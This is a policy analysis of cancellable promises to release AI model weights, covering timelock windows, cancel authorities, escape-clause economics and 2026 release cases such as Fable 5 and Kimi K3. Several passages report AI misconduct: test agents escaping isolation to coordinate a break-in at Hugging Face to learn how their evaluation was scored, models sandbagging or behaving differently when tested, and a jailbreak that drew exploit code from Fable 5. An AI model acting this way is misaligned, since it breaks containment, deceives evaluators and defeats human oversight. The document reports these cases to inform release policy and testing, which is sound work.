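Signing is usually the quickest step. In 52 emergencies whose timing Elem and Talmon could verify, small groups of key holders contained the problem in a median of about 30 minutes, councils took roughly 60 to 90 minutes, and full votes took days to weeks. In October 2024, the council of Radiant Capital, a lending service, needed almost two hours to halt a theft across several blockchains. But a cancel authority for AI weights would have to interpret test results that experts might dispute, so its deliberation could easily take weeks.

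The time needed to find a danger is harder to predict. A simple assumption is that testers have a constant chance of finding it each day. If they find it at a rate of *r* per day, the chance that they miss it in a short interval *h* is about 1 − *rh*. Multiplying these chances over *t* days, in ever shorter intervals, gives exp(−*rt*), where exp(*z*) means *e* to the power *z*. If the window lasts *T* days and the authority needs *D* days to deliberate and *S* days to sign, the chance of finding the danger in time is

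1 − exp(−*r* × (*T* − *D* − *S*)),

as long as *T* is greater than *D* + *S*. Otherwise it is zero.

Suppose testers need 30 days on average to find a dangerous capability, so *r* = 1/30. As in the 90-day release, the authority reserves 25 days to deliberate and five to sign. The last column of the table below shows the chance of detection multiplied by the 94.4% chance of getting five signatures out of eight.

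| Window | Time left for testing | Danger found in time | Danger found and release cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None | 0% | 0% |
| 60 days | 30 days | 63% | 60% |
| 90 days | 60 days | 86% | 82% |
| 120 days | 90 days | 95% | 90% |
| 150 days | 120 days | 98% | 93% |

With a 90-day window, *m* is about 18%, close to the invented 20% used earlier. Lowering the threshold to four signatures would reduce *m* to about 14%, and adding 30 days would reduce it to about 10%. A lower threshold makes wrongful cancellations more likely, while a longer window makes the recipient wait longer. At the rate of algorithmic progress given earlier, the computing power needed for a comparable model falls by about 23% over 90 days and 35% over 150 days.

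More time can also make a high threshold safer. Suppose members fail to sign only because they are slow, and 80% of them would respond within two days. If they respond at a constant rate, 96% would respond within four days, since the share still missing falls from 20% to 4%. The chance of getting five signatures out of eight then rises from 94.4% to 99.98%. Two extra days would help more than requiring one fewer signature, without making it easier for a minority to cancel a safe release. But extra time won't change the result if members refuse because they disagree about the evidence.

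Assuming a constant detection rate is probably too optimistic for long windows. Testers find the easiest problems first, and their methods may be unable to detect some dangers. If 10% of dangerous models have problems that the tests cannot detect, testers will catch at most 90% of dangerous models, however long the window.

A danger can also appear after the power to intervene has expired, as it did at the exchange Balancer. Its developers could pause some of its trading pools only during a fixed period after launch. Elem and Talmon report that when attackers exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team paused newer pools but could do nothing for older ones whose period had ended. Developers would be equally unable to intervene after releasing an AI model's weights.

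### A head start for defenders

A delay can also be useful if nobody cancels, because people can use the time to protect themselves. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four ways of deciding who should get access to a completed model, and when, if the model could be used for both attack and defense.

Commey distinguishes well-resourced adversaries, such as hostile states, from opportunistic ones who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. Hostile states can steal a comparable model, train their own or use a foreign one. Many defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open software, have fewer alternatives. Withholding a model can therefore delay defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop.

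Each policy's score is its benefits minus its harms over time, with later years counting for less. Open releases also receive a penalty for being irreversible. Commey calculated the scores for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including how fast adversaries find substitutes and how much misuse an open release would cause.

| Policy | How it works | Share of settings where it scored best |
|---|---|---|
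| Controlled access | The developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders get early access, and a public release follows | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone gets the weights at once, with removable safeguards | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone gets the weights at once, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

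These percentages depend on which settings Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With narrower ranges for the inputs, controlled access scored best in 7.7% of settings. With wider ranges, it scored best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Controlled access also scored best much more often where an open release would lead to more opportunistic misuse, rising from 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38.2% in the highest.

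Commey calls the inputs illustrative and did not estimate them from data. At the baseline settings, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, but it scored only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards (−1.067 against −1.112). The window was also close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so its length is not a recommendation.

The most useful part for choosing a delay is the formula for a head start. Selected defenders finish deploying their protection at a rate of *μ* per year, and adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of *λ* per year. A window of *τ* years gives defenders a head start only if they finish before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. At time *t*, the chance that defenders finish in a short interval *h* is *μ* × exp(−*μt*) × *h*, and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute is exp(−*λt*). Multiplying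 the two and adding up the results over the whole window gives

*P* = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*) × *τ*)).

At baseline, *μ* is 2.5 and *λ* is 0.95. Defenders therefore need about five months on average, and adversaries just over a year.

| Window | Chance that defenders get a head start |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.4% |
| 30 days | 18% |
| 90 days | 42% |
| 1 year | 70% |
| No public release | 72% |

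The two-day delays common in DeFi would thus give defenders almost no time to prepare. A one-year delay would provide most of the possible benefit, because in about 28% of cases the adversaries find a substitute first, however long the public release is delayed.

For short windows, the defenders' speed matters far more than the adversaries'. Commey cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. This gap between release dates may differ from the time a particular adversary needs. If adversaries needed 5.5 months on average, the chance of a head start would fall from 70% to 53% for a one-year window, but only from 18% to 17% for a 30-day one. Even a long window helps little if defenders are slow. In another of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and adversaries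 three months, and a one-year window gives only an 11% chance of a head start.

### Adding a right to cancel

Commey assumes that the developer commits to a release date and keeps it. The window gives defenders time to prepare, but nobody can use what they learn during it to stop the release. A right to cancel would make the window useful for testing as well.

At the end of the window, the model would either become public or stay under controlled access. Let *L* be the net harm avoided by cancelling the release of a dangerous model, and *B* the net benefit lost by cancelling that of a safe one. With *p*, *m* and *w* as before, and leaving aside the cost of running the cancel authority, the right to cancel is worth having if

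*p* × (1 − *m*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *w* × *B*.

With the earlier figures of 10% for *p*, 20% for *m* and 5% for *w*, this holds whenever *L* is more than about 0.56 times *B*. A dangerous release would usually do far more harm than that, so the case for allowing cancellation is strong even if the authority makes a fair number of mistakes. But this calculation treats the promise as fixed, and a recipient might respond differently to a promise that someone can cancel.

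Cancellation would also change how the best window depends on adversaries. Commey shows that if a head start is the only benefit of waiting, the best window shrinks toward zero as adversaries get faster at finding substitutes. If the release could be cancelled, waiting could still help even when adversaries are fast, because it could reveal a danger before the release. But cancelling would prevent less harm in that case, since the most capable adversaries would already have a similar model. It would mainly keep the model from opportunistic users.

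Multiplying the probabilities together probably understates the risk. If 10% of models are dangerous, the authority misses 18% of those, and defenders lack a head start 58% of the time, then by multiplication about 1% of releases would be both dangerous and unprepared for. But defenders cannot prepare for a danger that nobody has noticed, so a head start helps least with the models that the authority misses.

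Defenders also need to use the model during the window to gain a head start, but in the 90-day release described earlier, only the testing lab had access. The supplier could let selected security teams use the model over the internet without giving them the weights. This would add little risk of a leak, and the teams might find dangers that the lab missed.

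## What a right to cancel does to a promise of access

The case for a right to cancel looks weaker to a state that has given up its own frontier project, because any rule that lets someone stop a dangerous release also gives the supplier a possible way out of its promise of access. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) argues that most nations will reject binding rules on extreme AI risks unless the same bargain gives them access to the technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar bargain, in which states accepted restrictions on weapons in return for a promise to share peaceful technology, and many in the Global South think the suppliers delivered too little.

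An absolute promise of access would reassure recipients most, but a responsible supplier can't make one about a model that nobody has tested. Central banks and trade negotiators have a similar problem, because governments want to commit themselves but keep a way out in an emergency.

### Promises that can be broken at a price

Before an election, a government may be tempted to create jobs by letting inflation rise. If workers and firms expect this, they raise wages and prices in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the jobs. The government can avoid this by handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. But that banker may do too little in a severe recession.

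In 1992, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann modeled a government that can dismiss or override the central banker but takes a loss when it does. She explains in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003) that in an extreme crisis the banker gives way just enough that the government has no reason to step in.

Suppose the banker wants 2% inflation, and the government's loss is the square of the gap between actual inflation and the rate it wants. The government loses 4 if it overrides the banker. If it wants 3.5%, it loses 1.5² = 2.25 by accepting 2%, so it leaves the banker alone. If a crisis makes it want 5%, it would lose 3² = 9 by accepting 2%, so it would override. The banker therefore sets inflation at 3%, where the government loses 2² = 4 by accepting and gains nothing by overriding. The banker would have no independence if the government could override without loss, and would never need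 to give way if overriding were impossible.

In this model, the government influences the banker without using its power. A cancel authority could give in to pressure in the same way. If the supplier's government could replace the authority's members, at the price of some political damage, they might postpone a release whenever that government was angry enough, and nobody would see any interference. A recipient therefore shouldn't treat the absence of visible interference as proof that the authority is independent.

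*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) analyzes promises between governments. Two countries agree to keep tariffs low, but neither knows how hard its industries will press for protection in later years. An escape clause lets a country raise a tariff temporarily if it pays a penalty *k*. It then returns to the agreement, and the other country does not retaliate.

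Let *B* be what a government would gain this year by breaking its promise, and let *k* be the penalty for breaking it. If *B* is less than *k*, the government keeps the promise. If *B* is larger, it breaks the promise, pays the penalty and stays in the agreement, provided that *k* is no higher than a limit *K*. If *k* is above *K*, the government would rather leave the agreement for good.

At *K*, paying and leaving are equally attractive, so *K* equals the value of future cooperation. If cooperation is worth *v* more per year than a broken agreement, and the government values each year at a fraction *δ* of the one before, then

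*K* = *v* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

With *v* at $1 billion and *δ* at 0.8, *K* is $4 billion. A penalty far below that makes escapes frequent, while a higher one makes the agreement collapse the first time the pressure is strong enough. An agreement with a moderate penalty lasts longer, and it is easier to sign because neither government is stuck with terms that may turn out badly. A government that wants to stay in the agreement will pay the penalty voluntarily, so no court has to collect it. The other members only need a reliable way to confirm that it has paid.

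Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) pointed out in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* that the claim that escape clauses promote cooperation had gone largely untested for years. There is better evidence that governments prefer less burdensome escapes. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the official escape clause had to compensate foreign exporters or face retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that countries used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping duties, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onward. In the 1990s, negotiators tried to draw governments back to the official clause by barring retaliation during the first three years of each use.

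In an escrow for AI weights, too, a supplier could back out cheaply without formally cancelling. It could make its deposit late, deposit a weaker model than it promised, or press for repeated postponements. If only formal cancellation costs money, a supplier that wants to back out will use these methods instead. The agreement should therefore charge for all of them, although the first postponement could be free.

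Trade differs from model releases in two ways. Rosendorff and Milner analyze two identical countries, each of which tolerates the other's use of an escape clause because it may need to use one itself. A recipient that has closed its research program has no such clause. A tariff imposed under an escape clause is also temporary, whereas a recipient may never get a cancelled model.

If the number of deliveries is fixed, *K* falls as the series runs out. With the figures above and three models left, *K* is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about $1.95 billion. After the last delivery is due, there is no future cooperation to protect, so the supplier has no reason to pay any penalty. A recipient that foresees this will also trust the earlier promises less. The supplier should therefore put the penalty money in escrow at the start.

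Expectations can undermine even a well-chosen penalty. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studies governments that fix their exchange rate but face a political penalty if they change it. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages. Employment then falls, which gives the government more reason to devalue. The same penalty can therefore lead to a good outcome or to one much worse than a permanently fixed rate.

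Something similar could happen with AI weights. A recipient that expects the supplier to cancel will quietly start building its own model. The supplier will then see the recipient as a rival that has broken their agreement, and will have more reason to cancel.

Obstfeld also shows that the penalty must fall on the people who make the decision, because a loss to society as a whole is not enough to make them follow the best rule. A minister who can pay compensation out of the general budget may cancel more readily than one who has to defend the cancellation in public.

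### Should the recipient join or build?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a frontier model is worth $4 billion to a country and would cost $2 billion to build, for a net gain of $2 billion. If the country instead joins an access agreement for a fee of $1 billion, its net gain is $3 billion when the model arrives. If the model never arrives, the country loses the fee and another $3 billion while it rents weaker systems and rebuilds its research team, for a total loss of $4 billion.

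If *q* is the chance that the model never arrives, joining is worth

3 × (1 − *q*) − 4 × *q* = 3 − 7*q*

in billions of dollars. This is more than the $2 billion from building only if *q* is below 1/7, or about 14%. More generally, a recipient will accept a chance of non-delivery up to

(gain if delivered − gain from building) / (gain if delivered + loss if cut off).

Earlier examples assumed that 10% of models are dangerous, that the authority cancels 80% of those, and that it wrongly cancels 5% of safe models. The chance of non-delivery is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 12.5%, and the country narrowly prefers to join. The table shows the results for other rates of wrongful cancellation, with building always worth $2 billion.

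| Safe models wrongly cancelled | Chance of non-delivery | Value of joining | Value with $2 billion compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | $2.31 billion | $2.51 billion |
| 5% | 12.5% | $2.13 billion | $2.38 billion |
| 10% | 17% | $1.81 billion | $2.15 billion |
| 20% | 26% | $1.18 billion | $1.70 billion |

Without compensation, the country joins only if the authority wrongly cancels fewer than about 7% of safe models. If the country receives $2 billion after any cancellation (its fee back plus $1 billion), it can accept a rate of up to about 13%. If the supplier pays this compensation, the $2 billion also acts as the penalty *k*, so the supplier has no reason to seek a cancellation that would gain it less than $2 billion.

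At a 5% rate of wrongful cancellation, almost two-thirds of the cancellations are justified. The country may welcome those, since a dangerous model could harm it too, but it still ends up without a model. Thorough testing before the deposit would help the country by keeping more dangerous models out of the queue.

Compensation should cover only part of the loss, because a recipient that could expect the full $7 billion in this example would no longer care whether the model arrived. A supplier that has to pay for every cancellation also has a reason to hide dangers from the testers. The agreement could require the supplier to refund only the fee if an independent panel confirms the danger, and to pay the full $2 billion otherwise. But the panel would have to judge the same secret evidence as the cancel authority, and the losing side might not trust it either.

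These averages probably make joining look too attractive, because a political quarrel could block every promised model at once, perhaps during a crisis, when the recipient needs them most. Money would then be a poor substitute, since few other suppliers could sell the recipient a comparable model.

### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who could use it for defensive work.

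Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a US think tank. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

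The government cited national security. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that less capable models could do the same, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. S&P Global reported that the official in charge of export controls later said the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. Anonymous sources also mentioned a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos 5 this way, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's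 Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

There is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice, because officials can prevent the spread of a dangerous capability first and settle the technical argument later. The case is even stronger for model weights, which nobody can recall once they are released.

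On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The restrictions lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In return for their removal, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but blocks more harmless requests too.

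The directive shows that the fear of losing access is realistic, although it cut off American customers as well as foreign ones and didn't break a promise to deliver weights. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, concludes that even allies can lose a frontier model overnight if the US government chooses. It predicts that such restrictions will push more countries to build their own models or rely on open weights.

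The eighteen-day suspension was shorter than a single 30-day postponement in the design described earlier, but users could not know in advance how long it would last. Anthropic could solve the problem with a filter on its own servers, which would not work for released weights. If testers found a similar problem in weights waiting in a queue, the authority might have to choose between accepting the risk and cancelling the release permanently.

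### Legal orders to key holders

The Commerce Department has not published the letter or its legal basis. It most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security, a website on national security law. The act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Lawfare, another legal publication, explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would require.

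An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether giving people access to a hosted model counts as an export. That argument would probably be of little help to a country waiting for a model's weights, because sending weights is much closer to an ordinary export. A government may also be able to restrict access without an order. Axios reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government.

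A government can stop the supplier before a deposit, when no arrangement of key shares will help, but afterwards it has to stop other people. In the design with 11 key holders, of whom six must cooperate, a government that can give orders to six holders can block the release. This is true even if the cancel authority has approved the delivery and the escrow agreement gives the government no such power. If the orders are secret, the recipient may see only six servers that don't respond.

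The same government could instead order the six holders to use their shares to decrypt the model for its own use, if it could get a copy of the encrypted file. So no country should have power over more than five of the 11 holders, and preferably no group of close allies should either.

A server's location is only a rough guide to who can control it. The June directive applied to people based on their nationality, including employees of Anthropic itself. A key holder in a neutral country may have an American parent company, rent computers from an American cloud provider, or employ American engineers. The US government could also threaten a foreign holder with sanctions.

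The recipient can ask the supplier's government to join the agreement and issue an export license before the release enters the queue. A later government could still revoke the license, but only by breaking its own written commitment. The supplier could also promise to fight a blocking order in court, as RUSI notes Microsoft has done for its cloud services in Europe. But even a successful lawsuit might take so long that the model would be out of date by the time the recipient got it.

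A small legal risk can change the recipient's decision. In the earlier example, suppose the authority wrongly cancels 5% of safe models and there is no compensation. If a government also blocks 5% of the deliveries that the authority allows, the chance of non-delivery rises from 12.5% to 16.9%. Joining is then worth about $1.82 billion, and the country does better by building its own model.

### How to make the promise more reliable

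Recipients could have seats on the cancel authority so that they see the evidence before it decides. Two of eight seats would let them question weak evidence without enough votes to block a justified cancellation. However, the members would learn about dangerous capabilities, and a leak could help attackers. Countries not due to receive the model might judge more fairly, although one that already has it may want to keep it from others.

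Publishing the evidence for a cancellation would help recipients tell justified cancellations from political ones. Lohmann points out that voters can punish a government severely for breaking a commitment but rarely follow technical excuses. Specialists can recognize a good reason and forgive the breach. Germany's central bank regularly missed its targets for the money supply, but it explained each miss to specialists and kept its reputation.

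A cancel authority could aim its explanations at expert labs in the recipient countries. It would need published criteria, since the ENS dispute showed that members will otherwise apply their own. Anthropic has proposed four for judging ways around a model's safeguards:

- how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
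- how easily others could find it

An authority could adapt these criteria to whole models and publish its scores without describing the dangerous technique. But outsiders would still have to trust the scores, and some of the companies drafting the framework sell AI models. Lohmann also doubts that any audience has enough interest, information and power to hold international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund to their commitments. Recipients of AI models would have a strong interest, and some power if they could start building again, but they would depend on the authority for information.

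A halt could expire automatically after, say, 60 days unless the authority renewed it with fresh evidence, so an unsupported suspicion could not delay a release forever. But if the authority's members missed the deadline, or their tests took longer than expected, the model would be released even if it were still dangerous. Automatic expiry therefore suits a halt over a suspected danger better than a cancellation over a confirmed one.

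The supplier could also let the recipient use a cancelled model over the internet, which would provide some of the benefit without handing over the weights. In the numerical example, hosted access worth $2 billion would raise the acceptable chance of non-delivery from 14% to 20%, as the compensation did. However, the June directive cut off this kind of access within hours. Hosted access therefore helps when the authority considers the weights too dangerous to hand over, but not when the supplier's government wants to cut the recipient off.

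The weights of an earlier model are a more dependable fallback if the recipient already has them. The recipient might be a generation behind, but it could keep working while it negotiated or rebuilt its own program. At the first delivery the recipient has no earlier weights to fall back on, so the supplier could start the agreement by handing over an older model that testers already understand well.

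## What AI releases show about finding danger in time

The closest evidence on whether testers would find a danger before a release deadline comes from cases where developers announced a model before publishing its weights.

### OpenAI's two delays

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing news stories. It withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Over the following months it published four sizes, smallest first. By Commey's count, it released the largest version 264 days after the announcement.

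The delay let researchers study the smaller versions, and OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Waiting longer would have achieved little by then, because two computer science graduates had published their own copy of the largest version in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI released its next open language model in a less orderly way. The company promised it in March 2025 and in June postponed it until later in the summer. On July 11, shortly before the new launch date, chief executive Sam Altman postponed it again for more safety tests and gave no new date. OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models on August 5. Before the release, it retrained the larger one for harmful uses and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

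Commey counts gpt-oss as a same-day release because OpenAI formally announced the models and published the weights together. The wait from the first promise to the release was about four months, including 25 days from the last postponement. Altman could postpone as often as he liked without showing anyone the evidence. That did little harm when nobody depended on the models, but a country that had closed its own research program could not have known whether he was delaying for a safety test or because he was having second thoughts.

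### Eleven days with Kimi K3

The release of Kimi K3 looked more like an action in a timelock. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began offering the model over the internet on July 16, 2026. It promised in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* to release the full weights "by July 27, 2026". A page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, counted down the days, hours and minutes. Willison (2026) confirmed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the weights came out on July 27.

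"By July 27" set only a latest date, not a minimum delay as a timelock does, so testers could not count on having all eleven days. Moonshot said it was settling technical details with the companies that would run the model, so the wait was not meant for safety tests.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking skills anyway. They reported in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, that K3 was better than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model at hacking, but well behind the leading US models.

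One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

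The institutes could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Other people had trouble getting access at all. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that developers could not yet inspect or modify the model, which ruled out retraining it to see what it could do without its safeguards. AISI planned to run its usual tests on K3 once the weights were public, by which time no result could stop the release.

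Biology received even less attention. Before the weights came out, thezvi complained in the newsletter article *On Kimi K3* that open models get no standard testing for biological risks. K3 had just scored higher than any earlier open model on a test of judgment in computational biology, and users reported that it had no safeguards in that field.

A longer review was available under an order President Trump signed in June 2026, which asks developers to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft had set the limit at 90 days. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 30 days come before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners. But the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no power to block a release. Moonshot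 did not submit K3, according to thezvi.

There seems to be no public record of anyone trying to stop the release of the weights during the eleven days. On July 23, Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that a US official had accused Moonshot of using banned chips and copying the abilities of American models. The accusation concerned how Moonshot had made K3, not what people might do with it.

The Chinese government was better placed to intervene. A week before the launch, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The day after the launch, Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a speech in Shanghai. In August, Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the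 two. Anyone waiting for K3 therefore depended on a government that could have stopped the release and had no written rules for doing so.

The chance to intervene disappeared within hours of the weights' release. That same day, Willison found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

thezvi put the chance that people would regret the release at about 10%, and the chance that it was a serious mistake at about 2%. These are one writer's guesses. If they are anywhere near right, releases like this one will usually turn out fine, so a good outcome for K3 would be little evidence that eleven days is long enough.

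### Inkling and release by stages

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, did more testing before it released the weights of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests on weapons, hacking and other misuse, followed by tests at four outside organizations with early access:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
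- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

The company also retrained both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and hacking tests again. The retrained versions were no more dangerous than open models that people could already download, and Thinking Machines published the weights.

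It measured how much risk the release would add to what already existed. This is a sensible standard for a cancel authority, because blocking a model achieves little when an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if each developer may release a slightly more dangerous model than the last, a series of acceptable releases can lead to a model that nobody would have approved at the start.

For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. Selected defenders would use the model over the internet first, then vetted researchers would retrain or examine it, and then the public would get monitored access. Each stage should produce evidence about the next. The company would not automatically release the weights after these stages and might stop at monitored access permanently.

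Under this rule, nobody has to prove before a deadline that a model is dangerous. But if the evidence is unclear, the model stays at its current stage, so a country waiting for the weights would again depend on someone else's approval. The company has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to advance to the next stage or stop it from advancing, though it plans to publish more detailed rules. Until it does, outsiders cannot predict when it would release a model or check whether it had followed its own policy.

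### Should anyone promise a release in advance?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object to any precommitment to release weights. A developer that makes such a promise decides before it knows what the model can do. If next year's model turned out to help amateurs make a biological weapon, the developer would already have promised to release it.

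This objection is decisive against a release that cannot be cancelled. A right to cancel answers part of it, because the promise no longer covers a model that testers find dangerous. But inconclusive tests would not stop the release, so the case for a cancellable promise depends heavily on how good the tests are.

Supporters of release have two replies. One is that substitutes soon appear, so withholding a model achieves less than it seems to. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking skills by four to seven months, as mentioned earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

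AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On the simulated company network, where a model has to keep a long attack going, it got about as far as a model from the previous November. AISI considers this comparison weaker because it had fewer such networks. It also says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, and that the results apply only to hacking.

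This reply is convincing for a model that is already behind the frontier, as K3 and Inkling were. It is much less convincing for the first model with a new dangerous ability, because no substitute exists yet. This matters for a supplier that promises its best model, since that kind of model has the fewest substitutes. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

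The other reply is that defenders need capable models too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey recounts that the commercial models the team tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive records away from other companies.

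Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had released the weights. But Commey points out that a defender could also keep a vetted private copy of an unpublished model, or get emergency permission from a provider. The incident is therefore a better argument for giving weights to defenders than for giving them to everyone. It also supports private delivery to a government, which would want a model that still works when a foreign provider's filter blocks its requests.

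Both replies are relevant to when a cancellation should end. Thinking Machines observes that a model held back today may become less risky as defenses improve. Commey recommends that developers state in advance what would reopen a release decision, such as new weights from abroad or a large fall in running costs. A cancel authority could do the same. For example, if an open model later matched the test scores that led to a cancellation, the authority would have to justify keeping the original model locked.

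### What tests can miss

K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, it had about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing all ten, in which case the institutes would have reported that it could not complete the attack. At that rate, testers need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At a true rate of 1%, they need 299.

AISI estimates that one run on this network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 299 runs would cost less than $14,000. It is harder to get enough access to the model, as the K3 tests showed, and to repeat the exercise for every danger that matters. Attackers can also afford many attempts, although in a real network each failure might alert defenders, which the simulated network did not have.

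Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full abilities. When a model stalls partway through an attack, AISI cannot always tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill or loses track of a long task. Someone might later fix the second problem by improving the software around the model, without changing the weights. AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of the open models it tested, but people who download a model can spend years doing so.

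Some abilities appear only when many copies of a model work together. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Tests of one copy at a time would not have shown what such a group could do. The incident also showed that testing can cause harm before any release, so a lab that tests promised weights has to contain the model during the tests.

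According to METR, the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. A related and more awkward problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it, either by acting cautiously while people are checking or by doing badly on purpose at a dangerous task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

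A longer window does little about this, since a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize the next. Better access may help more. Testers who hold the weights can retrain the model to perform as well as it can and compare its behavior under different conditions. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's hosted version of K3 with the published weights running elsewhere without Moonshot's filter, and covered the model's awareness of testing. The audit is dated August 10, two weeks after the release, because outsiders could not have made that comparison before the weights were published. In the 90-day design described earlier, the lab would have the weights from the start.

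Real use also reveals problems that tests miss. The government learned of a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards within three days of the public launch, and that flaw led to the June 2026 export directive. A supplier should therefore offer a promised model as a hosted service during the window, as Moonshot did with K3. Customers' ordinary requests would show how the model behaves when nothing suggests a test, and the supplier could pass evidence of misuse to the cancel authority before the weights were released.

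### Days, months or no fixed date

Testers can compare a model's known skills with those of its rivals in a few days if they already have their tests and access to the model. K3's eleven days yielded a useful preliminary report on hacking, but no full set of hacking tests, no government assessment of biological risks, and no tests by outsiders on retrained versions. If the July 23 report had been alarming, a cancel authority would have had only four days to study it, hear objections and collect signatures. A window this short might be enough for a model like Inkling, but only if retraining tests had already shown that it was no more dangerous than existing open models.

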